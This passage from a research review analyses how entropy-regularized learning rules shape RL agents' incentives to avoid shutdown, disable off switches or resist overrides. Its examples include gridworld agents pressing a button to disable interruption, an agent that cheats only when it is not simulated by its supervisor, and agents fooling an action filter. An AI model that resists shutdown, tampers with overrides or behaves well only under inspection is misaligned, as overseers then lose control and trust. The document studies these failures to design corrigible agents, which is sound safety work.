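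They trained each method nine times with different random seeds and stopped unfinished episodes after 50 steps. With a fixed temperature, SAC made hardly any progress, and its estimate of future value kept climbing. When SAC could adjust the temperature, it eventually finished every time, but it learned more slowly. Finishing becomes attractive only once the entropy reward drops below 0.05 per step. When reaching the right end did not stop the episode, SAC easily learned the best behavior, which supports the explanation that ending the episode causes the problem.

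A more natural example is a simulated two-legged robot. It earns up to 300 for walking to a distant goal, and if it falls, it loses 100 and the episode ends. After about a million training steps, most of SAC's episodes reached the limit of 1,600 steps, but the robot spent them doing the splits on the ground instead of walking. In that position, it could collect entropy rewards without falling. By two million steps, the temperature had made these rewards very small, but the robot was still doing the splits.

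The entropy reward is the best explanation for why the robot kept doing the splits. The penalty for falling also gives a robot that can't walk a reason to stay on the ground, but Yu and colleagues trained two variants of SAC without the inflated reward, and these faced the same penalty and quickly stopped doing the splits. Lowering the temperature late in training may not undo such behavior, because a habit of prolonging episodes can outlast the incentive that produced it.

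An entropy reward can make an agent choose a worse state even after training has converged. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a small task in which the first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. The agent can collect enough extra entropy after the bad state to give that state the higher soft value. SAC converged on the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. If the bad state were one in which overseers could no longer stop the agent, it would have the higher soft value for the same reason.

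### Continuous actions can reverse the effect

Many robots choose actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. Entropy is then an integral over a probability density instead of a sum over probabilities. A density can exceed 1, so the entropy can be negative. For example, a uniform choice over a range of width w has entropy log w, which is negative if w is below 1.

Yu and colleagues point out that negative entropy reverses the incentive. Each step the agent keeps running now adds a penalty, so it tends to end the episode early even when staying on would earn more task reward. For corrigibility, this means the agent seeks shutdown instead of avoiding it.

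The sign of the entropy reward can depend on the units used to measure actions. Suppose a robot picks its steering angle uniformly from a range of half a radian, which is 28.6 degrees. The entropy is −0.69 if the programmer measures angles in radians and 3.36 in degrees. At a temperature of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the entropy reward lowers the value of continuing to run by 6.9 with radians and raises it by 33.6 with degrees, although the robot moves in the same way.

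The sign can also change during training. SAC adjusts the temperature to bring the policy's entropy toward a target, and that target is often negative. Yu and colleagues used −1 for SimpleChain and about −1.6 per action dimension for the walking robot. If an agent starts with positive entropy and ends near such a target, the entropy term rewards each extra step at first and penalizes it later. A test for shutdown avoidance early in training could therefore give the opposite result from a test at the end. However, the temperature is usually low by the end, so the effect is small.

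### Two ways to remove the incentive

The two variants that gave up the splits are SACLite and SACZero. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps only the entropy cost, so the agent gains no reward from entropy by staying on. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so an average step adds nothing. Both learned SimpleChain well.

For corrigibility, SACLite is the more complete remedy, because SACZero removes the incentive to avoid shutdown only on average. Suppose the agent in the example without a task spends half its time in a hall with four actions and half in a corridor with one. Its average entropy reward is 0.069 per step. After SACZero subtracts this average, the agent gets 0.069 for each step in the hall and −0.069 for each step in the corridor. If it expects to stay in the hall from now on, continuing to run is worth 6.9 and it will avoid shutdown, but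 if it expects to stay in the corridor, continuing to run is worth −6.9 and it will seek shutdown.

Removing the entropy reward seems to cost little in performance. Yu and colleagues compared SAC with SACLite on a wide range of simulated control tasks:

- On four robot-arm tasks, SAC did much worse on two.
- On four locomotion tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.
- On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control problems, SACLite did much better on three and about the same on the rest.
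- On six navigation tasks with a safety limit of one violation per 2,000 steps, SACLite met the limit by the end of training. SAC had trouble meeting it on the two tasks that involved pushing an object.

Most of these tasks can't end early, so reward inflation doesn't explain SAC's difficulties there. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing entropy reward makes values harder to learn and sometimes distracts the agent from the task. Developers therefore have good reasons to drop the entropy reward even if they aren't thinking about shutdown.

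### Agents that pursue only entropy

Some researchers treat the survival incentive as a feature. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle as a theory of animal and artificial behavior. According to this principle, an agent has no task reward and simply tries to keep its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. The value of a state is

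V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( (β H(S′|s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]) / α )

Here α is the weight on the entropy of the agent's actions, H(S′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state after action a, and β is the weight on that entropy. With β = 0, this is the soft value from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero. The four-action agent above is a simple case of this. An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave and where it has only one action. Its value is 0, the lowest possible, so the agent avoids it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a built-in "survival instinct".

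In the first of several simulated worlds used to test the principle, an agent moved among four rooms, each with food in one corner. It lost one unit of energy per step and died at zero. It wandered through all four rooms when it had plenty of energy, but headed for food with almost no randomness when it had only five units left. An agent that moved purely at random died before it had seen much of the space.

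Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared the entropy-seeking agent with one that was rewarded for staying alive. They increased the second agent's rate of random actions until it lived no longer than the first, which happened at 45%. Because they matched the lifetimes deliberately, the comparison can't show which objective is better for survival, and an agent that maximizes its expected lifetime without random actions should live at least as long as the first. But it does show that an agent without any reward for survival can stay alive about as long as a noisy agent trained to survive.

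The second world is closer to a conflict with an overseer. A mouse had to leave its home to eat while a cat chased it, and getting caught effectively ended the episode. The mouse often teased the cat and led it around an obstacle, leaving the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when its energy was high but risked capture to reach the food when its energy was low. The researchers computed the best policy directly from the value equation, so the evasion and something like a diversion came from the entropy objective alone, not from accidents of training.

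The result also holds for an agent that has to learn. Using SAC with every reward set to zero, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot whose episode ended if it fell. It learned to stay up and walk around, sometimes jumping and spinning. In later tests, five trained robots survived for nearly all of their 1,000-step episodes. When the researchers added an energy supply and a source of food, the robot went directly to the food and wandered only after eating.

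These agents also gather resources. In the four rooms, an agent with a small energy store ate much more often than one with a large store. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, describes the principle as reversing the usual view of motivation, so that rewarding states are a means to go on living. An entropy reward could therefore make an agent seek power supplies or computing time that its task does not require.

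Rewarding entropy in the outcomes of actions has a less consistent effect on survival. In another test, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, and its pushes sometimes failed on one half of the track. Agents with a higher β spent more time on that half, which in some settings greatly reduced how long they survived. The survival incentive is therefore clearest when the reward is for entropy in the agent's own actions, as in SAC and soft Q-learning.

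### The same agents with a KL penalty

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran an agent in the four rooms with a KL penalty toward a uniform policy and no reward. It moved at random and died very quickly. Its penalty was zero whether it was alive or dead, so it had no reason to look for food. This is the earlier zero-reward calculation applied to a world where the agent has to find food to stay alive.

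The exception is a reference policy that includes actions the agent can't take. The reference policy normally spreads probability over only the actions available to the agent, and a dead agent has only one. If a programmer instead kept the full list of actions in the reference policy everywhere, including after death, the dead agent would receive a penalty at every step for not taking actions it can't take. In the four-action example, running would still be worth 0, but shutdown would be worth −13.9, so the incentive to avoid shutdown would be as strong as with an entropy reward.

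Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find this choice of reference hard to justify. But it could easily arise by accident if a simulation keeps running after a shutdown and computes the penalty from a fixed list of actions. Developers who plan to use a KL penalty to avoid the survival incentive should first check what penalty their code applies after a shutdown.

### Randomness that disappears near death

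The newest test of the principle, in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), gives the agent incomplete information. The agent moved on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and could tell whether a source held food only by going there. It could store up to 30 units of energy, lost one per step and gained 15 from a meal. The researchers set the value of running out of energy to 0. Above 15 units, the agent moved freely between the two sources. At 15 or below, its choices became much more predictable and it headed for food.

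They compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which the designer specifies which states the agent should prefer. This agent had an explicit preference against running out of energy, and a fixed parameter controlled how random its choices were. It too became more predictable as its energy fell, but the more random the researchers made it, the sooner it died. At a setting where the two agents were similarly random and lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for the active inference agent.

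This comparison separates two effects that are often lumped together as "entropy regularization". Adding noise to an agent makes it worse at staying on, whereas rewarding it for future entropy makes it give up some randomness now so that it can keep acting randomly later. An agent rewarded this way could look erratic and harmless in routine tests, then act deliberately to avoid shutdown when one approached. Testers should therefore measure its behavior in situations where it can affect a shutdown, because its average randomness is a poor guide to what it will do there.

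### What the effect depends on

Entropy adds an incentive to avoid shutdown only if the agent is trained with an entropy reward. An agent trained with only an entropy cost may still avoid shutdown because of its task reward.

The incentive also depends on how the programmer represents a shutdown. Standard code sets the value of everything after an episode's end to zero. Many training programs also cut off long episodes at a time limit, and Yu and colleagues explain that the algorithm should then estimate values as if the episode had continued. If a programmer records shutdowns as time limits, the agent doesn't learn to expect any loss of reward from them. An override that leaves the episode running doesn't stop the entropy reward, so the next section discusses it separately.

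The designer can also represent shutdown as a state in which the agent can still choose among several actions that do nothing. With four such actions, shutdown is worth 13.9 in the example without a task, the same as running, and the incentive to avoid shutdown disappears. With eight, shutdown is worth 20.8 and the agent seeks it. This resembles Thorstad's Dreamland, except that here the number of harmless options does determine what the agent prefers. The fix is fragile because the designer has to match the number of useless actions to the freedom the agent has while running.

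Training without endings is practical in at least some cases. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, developed a version of SAC for tasks that never terminate. With simple changes to the rewards, it performed as well as or better than ordinary SAC and was less sensitive to the discount factor. It had more trouble when they also stopped returning the robot's body to a starting position, apparently because the robot then explored too little. Removing endings from training removes the usual source of the incentive, but the agent then never experiences a shutdown, so developers would have to test separately how it responds to one.

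Finally, the incentive affects the agent's choices only if some action makes shutdown more or less likely. Suppose that at every step there is a 5% chance that overseers shut the agent down, whatever it does. The value of running in the example falls from 13.9 to 2.3, but it falls equally for every action, so the agent's choices don't change. Even when some action does affect the chance of shutdown, a learning agent needs enough experience to discover which one.

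Researchers could test this directly by training one agent with an entropy reward and another with an entropy penalty in Hudson's shutdown gridworld, where an agent can push a button to disable a shutdown tile. If the calculations here are right, the first agent should push the button more often, and the difference should grow with the temperature and the discount factor. Removing the task reward would make the difference easier to interpret, because the second agent would then have no reason to push the button.

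## How the learning rule decides whether an agent resists being overridden

An override lets the episode continue, so the survival incentive from the previous section doesn't arise. But an override can still reduce the agent's task reward, and an agent that learns to expect this loss has a reason to avoid its overseers or disable the override. Whether a learning rule includes the expected loss in its value estimates depends on which next action it uses to estimate the value of the current one.

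### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets 0. Trying to fetch a box from outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

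Their remedy begins with how to describe the intervention. They treat it as a temporary change to the agent's behavior, not as an event in the environment. An interruption scheme has three parts: a rule I(s) for when to interrupt, a policy π_INT that the agent follows while interrupted, and a probability θ that an interruption takes effect once someone calls for it. The agent's actions then follow

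INT(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

where π is the agent's own policy. That policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a sequence of values of θ rising to 1 under which π still becomes optimal for the original task. The agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, even though interruptions take effect more and more reliably.

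Safe interruptibility is a property of learning, and it is narrower than corrigibility because a safely interruptible robot could still dismantle its off switch to use its parts. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) distinguishes its own question, when the best policy lets a person turn the agent off, from Orseau and Armstrong's question, when turning the agent off leaves its learning undisturbed.

### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa lacks it

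Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of Q-values and adjust one entry after each step. They move that entry toward different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose a robot is approaching an inspection point, where it can go on for a reward of 10 or wait for a reward of 0. The episode then ends. Half the time, an overseer at the point overrides the robot and makes it wait. On the way, the robot can walk straight there or first disable the override, which reduces its total reward by 1. Rewards are not discounted.

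Q-learning values the inspection point by its best action, so walking straight there is worth 10 and disabling the override first is worth 9. The robot therefore leaves the override alone. Sarsa averages over what actually happens at the inspection point, which lowers the value of walking straight there to 5. Disabling the override first is still worth 9, so the robot disables it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning converges to the same Q-values with or without interruptions, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also prove that interruptions can change what Sarsa learns, using a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5. One action earns 0.9 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1.8. The other earns 1 per step, for a total of 2 without interruptions, but leads through a state where an interruption forces an action that earns nothing. If interruptions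 take effect at least half the time, the second action is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa settles on the first.

"Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change. It draws the next action a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action actually taken, so a forced action never enters the target. This gives it the same guarantee as Q-learning.

The guarantee holds only if the agent explores, and interruptions can prevent that. If overseers always stop a robot at a certain spot, it never finds out what its other actions would do there. So θ has to stay below 1 and rise slowly. One schedule that works is to set the rate of random actions to 1/√n and θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. The chance of an uninterrupted random action is then at least 1/n, and these chances add up to infinity, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. But the agent has a 10% chance of disregarding an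 interruption on the hundredth visit and a 1% chance on the ten-thousandth. A real emergency stop has to work every time, so developers would need a separate mechanism for it.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, so being very good at learning doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. They don't settle whether methods that search directly over policies can have the property.

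### Four objectives, two of which ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt generalize this setting with the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to the ordinary decision process, P_A(a|π,s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. The function can describe a supervisor who takes over in certain states, a damaged motor, or an inspector who examines the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

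In an ordinary decision process, several ways of stating the learning problem lead to the same best policy. They come apart once P_A modifies the actions:

| Objective | Example | Next action in the value estimate | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best one | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | A fresh draw from the agent's policy | Ignores them |
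| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | Avoids states where they are costly |
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | None, only total reward counts | Avoids them in any way that pays |

Virtual Sarsa is another name for Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies test many variations of a policy and keep whichever score best.

Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether P_A appears in the equation it solves. Researchers had often explained the difference by whether the algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. But Virtual Sarsa learns the value of its own current policy and still ignores overrides.

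The last two rows of the table also differ from each other. An empirical Sarsa agent steers toward states with fewer overrides that reduce its reward, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance, but it doesn't adjust its current action to avoid triggering an override. A reward maximizer does both, and can learn to look harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

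### Extending the argument to entropy

Neither of these papers treats entropy regularization. The extension that follows is a derivation, not a published theorem. Soft Q-learning solves

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ τ log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ) ]

and the argument has four steps:

1. The right-hand side doesn't contain P_A. The sum runs over every action available in the next state, whatever overseers do there.
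2. If no Q-value changes by more than x, the soft value changes by no more than x. Each update therefore shrinks errors by at least the factor γ, and the equation has only one solution.
3. With suitable learning rates, soft Q-learning converges to that solution as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Overrides change how often it visits a state, but not the solution.
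4. At a fixed temperature, and with bounded rewards, the softmax policy gives every action at least some minimum probability p. If overrides take effect with probability 1 − 1/n on the nth visit, each action still has a chance of at least p/n, and these chances add up to infinity.

The closest published result is in El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They call a learning rule neutral if, given the state, the executed action and the current Q-values, neither the update nor the data it uses depends on the interruption probability. They prove that a single agent with a neutral rule and enough exploration meets their version of safe interruptibility. Soft Q-learning is neutral, but their proof of sufficient exploration covers only agents that act greedily apart from occasional random moves. Step 4 gives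 the corresponding proof for softmax agents.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' definition also suits entropy-regularized agents better, because it requires only that interruptions leave the updates unchanged. Orseau and Armstrong require the agent to become optimal for the task, which a softmax agent at a fixed temperature never does, even if nobody overrides it.

SAC replaces the table with two neural networks, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates Q-values. The actor influences the critic through the soft value (*Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, 2025), which SAC estimates with an action newly sampled from the actor. The pseudocode in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) shows that the actor's update also averages over newly sampled actions. SAC is thus virtual Sarsa with an entropy reward, and it should ignore overrides for the same reason virtual Sarsa does.

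A2C and PPO will probably learn to resist being overridden, because they estimate returns from the rewards that followed the executed actions, and overrides lower those rewards. An entropy term in the loss does not change the estimated return, so it does not cancel this effect.

The inspection example shows how far apart the two kinds of agent are. The table gives the probability of disabling the override if both choose by softmax:

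| Temperature | Soft Q-learning | Entropy cost with executed returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 27% | 98% |
| 4 | 44% | 71% |

Under soft Q-learning, disabling the override is worth 1 less than walking straight on, whatever the temperature. The agent has no incentive to tamper, but at a temperature of 1 it still does so by chance in about one in four episodes. Safe interruptibility removes the incentive but doesn't prevent these accidents, so the earlier advice to make tampering worse than the alternative by several times the temperature still applies.

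Whether the entropy is a reward or a cost doesn't determine whether an agent resists being overridden. A2C with an entropy reward would still count overrides in its returns. SACLite, a variant of SAC that keeps only the entropy cost, draws the next action from its own policy and should ignore overrides. It also lacks the survival incentive, which makes it the most attractive of these methods for corrigibility. Its weakness is that without the entropy reward, step 2 of the argument fails, and the equation may have several solutions. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that interruptions can then influence which solution the agent reaches.

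A developer could try to repair A2C by reweighting its data. Each executed action is weighted by the agent's own probability of choosing it, divided by the action's probability when overrides are included. At the inspection point, going on gets a weight of about 2 and waiting a weight near 0, which brings the estimated value back to 10. The developer has to know how likely overrides are, and the method works less well as overrides become more reliable. If they take effect 99% of the time, the rare uninterrupted step gets a weight of 100 and the estimates become very noisy.

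An entropy reward can also give an agent an incentive to seek overrides. Programs often estimate entropy from a single action as −log π(a|s), which is right on average only if the action came from the policy. Suppose an override forces an action that a two-action policy would choose 1% of the time. The policy's true entropy is 0.06, but the estimate from the forced action is 4.6. If an on-policy method uses this estimate as a reward at a temperature of 1, the agent gains about 4.5 in extra reward from each such override. SAC avoids the problem by estimating entropy from fresh actions drawn from its current policy.

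### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test worlds for safety problems, contains the first well-known experiment on this question. In the off-switch world, an agent walks through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One corridor tile interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. A safely interruptible agent would walk straight toward the goal without pressing the button, even though it would be interrupted half the time.

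After a million training steps each, A2C had learned to press the button and Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of Q-learning, had not. Rainbow's result matches the prediction of Orseau and Armstrong's theory.

Entropy regularization is unlikely to explain the difference between A2C and Rainbow, although only A2C used it. The entropy weight started between 0.01 and 0.1 and fell linearly to 0 or 0.01 over the first 500,000 steps. Because rewards were divided by 50, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to 5 points. Suppose an uninterrupted walk earns 40 points. Walking straight on then averages −30, because half the episodes end near −100. Pressing the button lowers the return by about 4 points, to 36. The gap of 66 points is 13 times the highest entropy weight and 130 times the lowest starting value. The agents' discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the gap by about a third. Entropy at this level could hardly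 have stopped A2C from pressing the button, and the incentive to press it comes from the returns.

The two agents also differ in many other ways. Rainbow learns from stored experience, explores by taking random actions at a declining rate, and looks one step ahead before relying on its value estimate. A2C learns from fresh experience in stretches of five steps. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

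A second world in the same set gives cleaner evidence. An agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points can drink whisky for 5 points, after which it acts randomly 90% of the time. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow once with its usual Q-learning update and once with a Sarsa update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, while the Sarsa version walked around it. Only the update rule changed, which supports the claim that the rule decides whether an agent takes modified actions into account.

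### Results for four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests in slightly altered worlds with an algorithm for each of their objectives, and added a third test of their own:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under simulated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, cheats in both |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, cheats in both |
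| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, cheats in both |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, cheats only there |

The results match the theory, except that Virtual Sarsa's rate of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. The paper attributes this rise to instability from a fixed learning rate.

No algorithm did well on both of the first two tests. An agent that ignores modifications to its actions leaves the off switch alone but also ignores damage to itself, while an agent that takes them into account avoids the damage but interferes with the off switch. To get both right, a designer has to decide which modifications the agent should learn from and encode those differently from the rest.

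In the third test, the agent chooses between doing a task for real and doing it in simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Honest work earns a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, and cheating earns 1 more in each. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent. If the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, which earns −3.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa cheat openly and keep getting caught, scoring an average of −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa anticipates the abort and retreats to the simulation, where it averages 0.6. The evolution strategy behaves well in simulation but cheats in reality, and averages 2.7. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended the same way. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

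Entropy would weaken that advantage. At a temperature of 1, an ideal soft Q-learning agent cheats in 72% of simulations and 73% of real tasks. A supervisor who runs one simulation misses the cheating 28% of the time, so about 20% of real tasks would end in cheating that the supervisor failed to stop. A deterministic agent that cheats would get caught every time. Supervisors who know that the agent is random could easily fix this by running ten simulations and aborting if any of them shows cheating, which would reduce the misses to a few in a million.

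None of the four algorithms had an entropy term, and the first three explored by acting randomly 10% of the time. No published study appears to have repeated the off-switch test while varying only the entropy weight. The most informative test would train SAC at several temperatures, once with the critic's target using next actions sampled from the current policy and once with it using the next actions actually executed. According to the derivation, only the agent trained on executed actions would learn to seek out the button, though both agents would press it by accident more often at higher temperatures.

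### How overrides can still affect learning

These guarantees all assume that the program records the executed action. If the robot at the inspection point proposes to go on and the overseer makes it wait, the program has to store "wait, reward 0". If it stores "go on, reward 0" instead, going on appears to be worth only 5. The agent then learns the override as part of its environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to disable it just as a Sarsa agent does. A soft Q-learning agent would disable it 98% of the time at a temperature of 1. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation of Rainbow for this reason.

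They also restricted Rainbow to one-step returns. Longer returns include the rewards from several executed actions, including overrides, before adding the value estimate. They note that with three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Adding multi-step returns to SAC to speed up learning would likewise remove some of its indifference to overrides.

SAC's automatic temperature adjustment gives overrides another way to affect what the agent learns, because it depends on the policy's average entropy over stored states, and overrides change which states are stored. Suppose overseers keep sending a robot from an open floor, where it moves freely, back into corridors, where it moves predictably. The average entropy falls, the algorithm raises the temperature, and the robot becomes more random everywhere. A fixed temperature avoids this, but neural networks share parameters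 between states, so extra training on the states where overrides send an agent can still change its behavior elsewhere. El Mhamdi and colleagues raise the concern about shared parameters and leave it for future work.

A KL penalty doesn't change the derivation, because the corresponding soft value depends on the reference policy and not on the override rule. The exception is when developers have fitted the reference policy to records of overridden behavior, because the objective then depends on the overrides too.

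### When an interruption is part of the environment

Q-learning loses its protection if the program represents an interruption as a change of state. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested this arrangement for a different purpose. In one of its gridworlds, the episode ends unless the agent disables an off switch within the first two steps. An ordinary Q-learning agent disabled the switch and went on to its goal. Because the switch ends the episode instead of replacing an action, taking the maximum over next actions doesn't remove the lost reward from the agent's value estimates.

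An override can also have this effect by accident. In the training scheme of Balogh (2026), *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, an overseer blocks a harmful proposal and the correct action is taken instead. The learner's own branch of experience ends there, so it experiences a termination even though people in that world see a correction. Balogh also gives the learner a switch that removes the overseer, and derives how small the reward for care must be, relative to the learner's other rewards, for the learner to use it.

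Penalizing an agent for triggering an override raises a related problem. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compared ways of correcting unsafe actions on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and found that penalizing the agent whenever the safety check intervened improved training. Such a penalty makes sense if the agent can avoid it only by acting safely. But if the agent can also disable the check, and the program assigns the penalty to the action the agent proposed, even a Q-learning agent has an incentive to disable the check.

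Similarly, if an agent plans with a model of the world that includes the overseer, it can predict how much reward it would lose by being overridden, even though its original learning rule ignored overrides.

### Several agents learning together

The protection can also fail when other agents are learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake. The car behind, which carries Bob, learns that if it follows very closely, Adam is too afraid of a collision to brake. Bob's car has therefore learned to prevent overrides of Adam's car, even though nobody ever overrides Bob's.

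"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" proves that Q-learning agents that observe only their own actions can lack safe interruptibility, even in a game with a single state. Overriding one agent changes its actions, which changes the rewards the other agent observes. Entropy doesn't help because the overrides affect learning through those rewards. Agents that can observe everyone's actions remain safely interruptible.

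For agents that can't, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling every interruption and discarding the experience from that step. This works if the decision to interrupt depends only on the situation and the chosen actions. If overseers wait to see the outcome and discard the experience when it is bad, the agents learn that bad outcomes never happen.

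## What the link to robust control says about interruptions

The overrides in the previous section happened during training, so the agent could learn from them. Robust control deals with disturbances that an agent may first meet after training, such as a heavier load, a blocked path or a mistake in the reward. A robust agent still earns a good return in the worst case it prepares for. Some entropy-regularized agents are provably robust in this sense, which supports two opposite predictions about corrigibility. The agent may carry on despite an interruption if the interruption is just another disturbance, but it may accept correction if robustness to a wrong reward works like doubt about the reward.

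### Robustness to changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove two theorems about agents with an entropy reward at τ = 1. In the first, an imaginary adversary looks at the agent's policy and then replaces the reward r with another reward r̃. The adversary has a budget ε and must satisfy

E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp(r(sₜ,a) − r̃(sₜ,a)) ] ≤ ε

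The left side grows quickly if the adversary makes a large cut to the reward of any action. For every policy that gives each action some probability, the worst case is then

min over r̃ of E[ Σₜ r̃(sₜ,aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ] + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy also has the best worst-case return.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a choice between two actions worth 2 and 1. Suppose the adversary's budget is log 2, just enough to allow the original rewards. The softmax agent takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response is to lower that action's reward by 0.38 and raise the other's by 0.62, which makes both worth 1.62, so the agent is guaranteed 1.62. It would be guaranteed only 1.31 if it always took the better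 action, and 1.50 if it chose evenly.

Whether a higher temperature makes the agent more robust depends on how one sets the adversary's budget. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) show that the set of rewards around a given r shrinks as the temperature rises. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, find that it grows. They study state entropy, which rewards an agent for spreading its visits over many states, but the results differ because of the budget. They always give the adversary a large enough budget to leave the reward unchanged, and the budget this requires rises with the temperature.

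### Robustness to changed dynamics

In the second theorem, the adversary changes the environment's transition probabilities from p to p̃. This is closer to an interruption, because an agent that tries to continue working ends up somewhere else. The adversary must satisfy

E[ Σₜ log Σₐ Σₛ′ p(s′|sₜ,a) / p̃(s′|sₜ,a) ] ≤ ε

The guarantee applies to an agent trained on an altered reward, not on the reward r that the designer cares about:

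r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

Here T is the number of steps and H(s′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, and the second term rewards the agent for going where the next state is hard to predict. All rewards must be positive. The return under the worst permitted dynamics then satisfies

min over p̃ of E[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≥ T exp( E[ Σₜ ( r̄(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ] )

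where the right side uses the training dynamics. This is only a lower bound, so the true worst case could be much better.

The theorem does not cover an SAC agent that is both trained and judged on r. Eysenbach and Levine point out that such an agent is robust under a different reward. They add that the altered reward can be hard to compute because it requires knowledge of the dynamics.

### Does the theorem cover interruptions?

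Suppose each action normally leads to one known next state, but an overseer interrupts the agent with probability q and sends it to a different state. The normal next state then has probability 1 − q under the new dynamics, so the ratio p/p̃ is 1/(1 − q) for every action. The interruption adds −log(1 − q) to the divergence:

| Chance of interruption at a step | Added divergence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
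| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 99% | 4.61 |
| 100% | infinite |

The theorem gives no guarantee about an off switch that always works if the agent never saw it work in training, because no finite budget includes a stop that is certain to happen.

The guarantee may not cover even unreliable interruptions. In a deterministic environment with four actions, the undisturbed dynamics already use log 4, or 1.39, of the budget at every step, because the formula sums over all four actions. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the budget is at least the policy's average entropy times the number of steps, but with four actions that entropy is at most 1.39. An agent that takes one action 71% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three has an entropy of 0.92. Over ten steps, its guaranteed budget is 9.2, while the undisturbed dynamics need 13.9. This lower bound is too small to include even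 the environment the agent trained in, so it leaves no budget for an interruption.

The actual budget may be larger, because Eysenbach and Levine's exact expression adds the entropy of the adversary's own transitions. Calculating how much that adds requires finding the worst-case dynamics. There is a similar gap in their worked example with continuous actions, where a disturbance that only makes movement noisier uses 5.65 of the budget, but the most random policy on that range of actions has an entropy of 3.00.

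A guarantee about return would also not specify how the agent earns it. An agent could do well under interruptions by collecting reward early, finding another route or disabling the off switch. Only the last is clearly a failure of corrigibility, but the theorem doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

### What the altered reward does to the off switch

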